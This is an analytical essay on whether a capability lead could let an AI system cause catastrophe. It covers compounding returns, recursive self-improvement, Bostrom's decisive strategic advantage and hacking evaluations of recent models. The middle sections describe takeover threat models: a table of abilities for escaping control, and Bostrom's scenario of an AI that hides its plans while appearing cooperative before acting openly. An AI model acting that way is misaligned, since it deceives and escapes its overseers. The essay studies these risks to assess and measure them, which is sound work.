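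There is some evidence that stronger chess play involves thinking that is less like a human's. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers that produce its better play. The deeper layers could still contain ideas that people would understand if someone found a way to describe them, as Schut and colleagues did for some of AlphaZero's ideas.

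Yampolskiy requires complete accuracy and complete understanding, a standard people rarely meet when they explain their own decisions. He notes that most people cannot say how they recognise a face. A mathematician can learn the main idea of a proof and use it elsewhere without remembering every detail. Yampolskiy would reply that there is "a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it", which is a fair point when the missing detail could make the answer wrong.

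The Riemann hypothesis will be a good test of whether AI help can keep making hard proofs readable, because its first proof is more than 250,000 pages long.

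## How much would a large gap matter for catastrophic risk?

An AI system that outperforms everyone at a task is dangerous only if success at that task brings enough power to do harm. In the complexity argument that Branwen reconstructed, premise 4 is that solving a slightly larger instance of a problem brings only a slightly greater reward, and premise 5 is that slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run. If both were true, only very large gaps would be worth worrying about.

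### When a little more is worth a lot

Premise 4 fails wherever the reward depends on passing a threshold. An attacker who can factor numbers of up to 1,000 bits gets nothing from a 1,024-bit RSA key, but raising that limit by 2.4 per cent would let them read everything the key protects. Thresholds can also protect people, because the attacker then gains little from further progress until they can factor 2,048-bit numbers, the next common key length.

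Competition has a similar effect. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions horses that win races by a fraction of a second and shipping companies whose profits are only a few per cent of revenue. Suppose a shipping company takes in $100 million and spends $97 million. Better planning that cuts its costs by 1.5 per cent saves about $1.5 million, which raises its profit by almost half. The advantage may not last, because rivals can buy the same software, and customers will then get much of the saving through lower prices. A company whose routes are already within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible also has almost nothing to gain from better ones.

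So premise 4 is false as a general rule, but how much a small lead matters depends on the contest. It matters most when the winner takes everything and nobody can copy the method.

### Small edges over many rounds

Branwen objects that premise 5 ignores compound growth. Take again the 60-cent ticket that has a 70 per cent chance of paying a dollar. If a trader who knows the odds stakes a quarter of her money on each such ticket, a win increases her money by a sixth and a loss reduces it by a quarter. In ten typical bets she wins seven and loses three, which multiplies her money by

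(7/6)^7 × (3/4)^3 ≈ 1.24

After 500 bets with typical luck, she has about 49,000 times what she started with, so $35 has become $1.7 million.

Something like this may have happened. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports that a start-up founder told him the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. An edge like the trader's would be enough to produce that gain with two or three bets a day. But the founder is the only source for the figure, and people whose AI lost money are less likely to talk about it.

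Growth at that rate also can't last. Another seven months of it would turn the $2 million into more than $100 billion, and long before then the AI's own bets would move prices enough to remove its edge. A small advantage can compound into an overwhelming one only while the gains can be reinvested.

They also need enough rounds to outweigh luck. Suppose one government's major decisions succeed 60 per cent of the time and its rival's succeed 50 per cent of the time. After five decisions each, the better government has more successes only about half the time and fewer about a quarter of the time. After 500 decisions each, it would almost certainly be ahead, but no government makes 500 decisions as important as whether to go to war.

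In a 2026 forecasting contest, the winning team's lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 93.5 per cent of the time. Even if the professionals really are 0.26 points better, they would need nearly 600 times as many questions to show it by the usual statistical standard.

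### Adding more copies

The complexity argument also assumes that if each AI system makes little difference, all of them together make little difference. Branwen replies that machines no better than people would still transform society if they ran on every phone. Running a second AlphaZero takes only another computer, whereas producing a human world champion at Go takes a pool of millions of children and at least 15 years of training.

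This is convincing for work that many copies can share, such as searching software for flaws. For other work, numbers are a poor substitute for ability. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that no number of chimpanzees can match one person's intellectual output. In Wilson's contest, adding 264 weaker AI forecasters to the ten best made the team much worse, and the full team of 274 finished 12 points per question behind the professionals.

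Cheap copies could also narrow the gap between groups of people. Genewein and colleagues expect much of the cognitive work that AI does today to become a commodity, with many interchangeable suppliers. That would make everyone more capable, including criminals, but would give no group a lasting lead.

### Returns on cognitive work

Self-improvement is the kind of compounding that matters most for catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear reaction, in which k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For an AI system, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

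If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", which is the complexity argument in another form. Suppose w units of work improve an AI system by log w. A million units then improve it by 13.8. If the system adds that 13.8 to the original million units and tries again, the improvement grows by only about 0.00001.

With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth without any one system becoming far more capable than the rest. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted that the world economy would then double in somewhere between a month and a year. With k well above 1, an AI system improves itself until it is far more capable than everyone else. Yudkowsky considers this the most likely outcome. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI system could make the equivalent changes to itself.

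The speed of each round matters as much as the return. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, an investment that grows by 0.1 per cent an hour, with all gains reinvested, grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that grows 100-fold in a year. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI system to start by rewriting its own code and renting computers rather than building chip factories, which takes years.

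Yudkowsky's main evidence that k could be large comes from evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements in the brain do not seem to have become much harder to find. But this is weak evidence about whether ideas for improving AI become harder to find, and he admits that nobody understands the possible algorithms well enough to calculate k. Genewein and colleagues accept that self-improvement could make the growth rate itself increase, but they call it a strong assumption that this would continue for long. In finite systems, growth usually levels off into an S-shaped curve.

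The scenario requires an AI system to solve several different kinds of problem. It has to do better computer science than its makers, obtain more computing power quickly, and then turn its thinking into physical power. Yudkowsky's example of the last step was predicting how proteins fold and then building molecular machinery. AlphaFold has since solved much of the folding problem, but no such machinery has followed. This doesn't refute the scenario, because AlphaFold cannot plan or act, but it suggests that predicting how proteins fold was a smaller step towards physical power than it looked in 2013.

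### A decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his list of six abilities that would help an AI system gain one. He said a system had one of these "superpowers" only if it substantially exceeded the rest of civilisation combined in that ability.

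| Ability | Use in a takeover | How a system could tell whether it was succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Improving intelligence | making itself more capable | partly from automatic tests |
| Strategy | reaching distant goals against opposition | slowly, from few examples |
| Social manipulation | gaining support and escaping control | from how people respond |
| Hacking | obtaining computers and money, escaping control | often within seconds |
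| Technology research | weapons and surveillance | from experiments |
| Making money | paying for everything else | from profits |

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI system first improves itself, then prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and finally acts openly. The secret stage depends on strategy and manipulation, which are hard to practice. If existing AI systems are a guide, superhuman hacking could arrive well before superhuman strategy.

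Aaronson's remark that machines would need only better heuristics than ours sets a weaker requirement, but it leaves open which heuristics must be better and by how much. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, adds that even a fast method for every NP problem would automate only the kinds of creativity whose results a program can quickly check. Such a method would not automate planning to take power, because a program can't quickly check whether such a plan would work.

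An AI system could also cause a catastrophe without taking over the world. A system that destroyed both itself and much of civilisation would have no strategic advantage, and it would need to solve fewer problems than one that intended to stay in control.

Readers commenting on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) debated how large a lead would have to be. One estimate was that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be equivalent to $10 trillion a year, only about a tenth of world output today. A company that spent $50 billion a year would need to become just 200 times as productive to match that. One reader objected that a group wouldn't have to outproduce everyone, only to overcome the world's main armies.

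The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company would be to steal theirs. He thought a decisive advantage was plausible mainly if AI abilities jumped quickly and surprised most of the world.

The same readers disagreed about the historical precedent of Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Both men also had many local allies, and European diseases killed many of their opponents. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, answered that an AI system could find human allies too, for example by advising one side in a war. The precedent therefore shows that a small group can win without having most of the resources itself, but it doesn't show that better technology was enough.

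The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is evidence to the contrary. The United States was far ahead in the most destructive technology of the time, but it had few bombs at first and did not take over the world. We can't know what a less restrained government would have achieved.

Some people expect a short lead in AI to be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" during a rapid intelligence explosion. In that time, one side might go from roughly human-level systems to far better ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also suggests that a small initial American lead could compound into a much larger one.

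*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that very advanced AI would provide a decisive advantage over a country whose systems are only slightly behind, though it might provide one over a country with today's systems. The paper also discusses the view, based on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. On this view, a better design gives an advantage only after factories have built enough of the weapons.

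The expectation of a large gap could be dangerous even if the gap never appeared. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a government that expected to fall hopelessly behind might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

### A measured jump in hacking

Hacking is among the best measured of Bostrom's six abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic started a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. The company considered the model too dangerous to release more widely.

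Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The jump was therefore real, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was probably closer to four months than seven.

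It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, heavily checked software that AI tools had already examined, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in judging which were real and serious.

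These figures compare the model only with other models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as equal to elite human researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, at least 17 times as fast as usual. This speed is an efficiency gap over human experts, and it becomes a solubility gap when defenders have to fix a flaw before an attacker uses it.

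In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute also called the model a step up. But Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which matter most for a catastrophe.

### Power from other sources

Intelligence and power don't always rise together. Branwen notes that a mouse has 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet people came to control the planet. But an elephant has more neurons than a person, 267 billion, and people decide whether elephants survive. In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a person is to a mouse.

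Much of human power comes from knowledge and institutions that people built up long after human brains stopped evolving to be larger. AI systems get most of the written knowledge from training, but they don't start with the armies, laboratories, legal authority or trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on such limits. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend placing the main defences outside AI systems as well. For example, suppliers can screen orders for dangerous biological materials, whether or not an AI system helped the customer.

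They also expect AI to help defenders, who can use it to search their own systems for flaws before attackers do. Project Glasswing is an example, and Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. But a repair protects only those who install it, and an attacker may need just one unrepaired machine. Epoch AI warns that if everyone had tools like Mythos Preview, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. A weakness in the mathematics behind encryption takes even longer to fix, because organisations have to replace the algorithm.

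Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret, so their argument does not cover the setting where a decisive advantage would matter most.

A lead in mathematics also need not carry over to dealing with people. Six months after AI systems began solving famous open problems, they were still about level with professional forecasters. They may be further along in persuasion. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported on online debates in which GPT-4 had a few personal facts about its opponent. GPT-4 was the more persuasive side in about 64 per cent of the debates where one side was more persuasive. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that events have already refuted their predictions about forecasting and persuasion or soon will. The debates don't settle the prediction about persuasion, because it concerned trained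 people and GPT-4's opponents were members of the public.

### Evidence that would show a dangerous gap

For hacking, the most useful test would pit an AI attacker against well-defended systems whose defenders had equally good models and the same budget. If the attacker usually won, giving everyone the same tools would not be an adequate defence. A rise in the share of real-world attacks that succeed before anyone can repair the flaw would also suggest that equal access is not enough.

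In forecasting, a large lead over professionals that lasted for several seasons would be strong evidence. According to Wilson, the leading AI team was 20 points per question behind the professionals in mid-2025 and level with them in the summer of 2026, so a lead could appear soon. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another contest in August. The comparison should also allow the professionals to use AI, because if they still added something, a person with AI would remain a match for the AI alone.

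Studies of persuasion would have to use trained negotiators and decisions with serious consequences, such as moving money or breaking a security rule, and check whether people still held to the decision weeks later. Strategy is harder to test because each trial takes a long time. Researchers could pit AI systems against experienced officers in hundreds of war games, or give AI systems and human managers identical small businesses to run and compare the audited accounts after several years.

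The most important quantity to measure may be k. AI companies could report how quickly their research advances with and without AI help, using the same amount of computing, and whether each new model speeds it up more than the last. Growing gains would be a warning that a lead of a few months could become much larger. But a decisive advantage would still be unlikely if rivals kept catching up within months.
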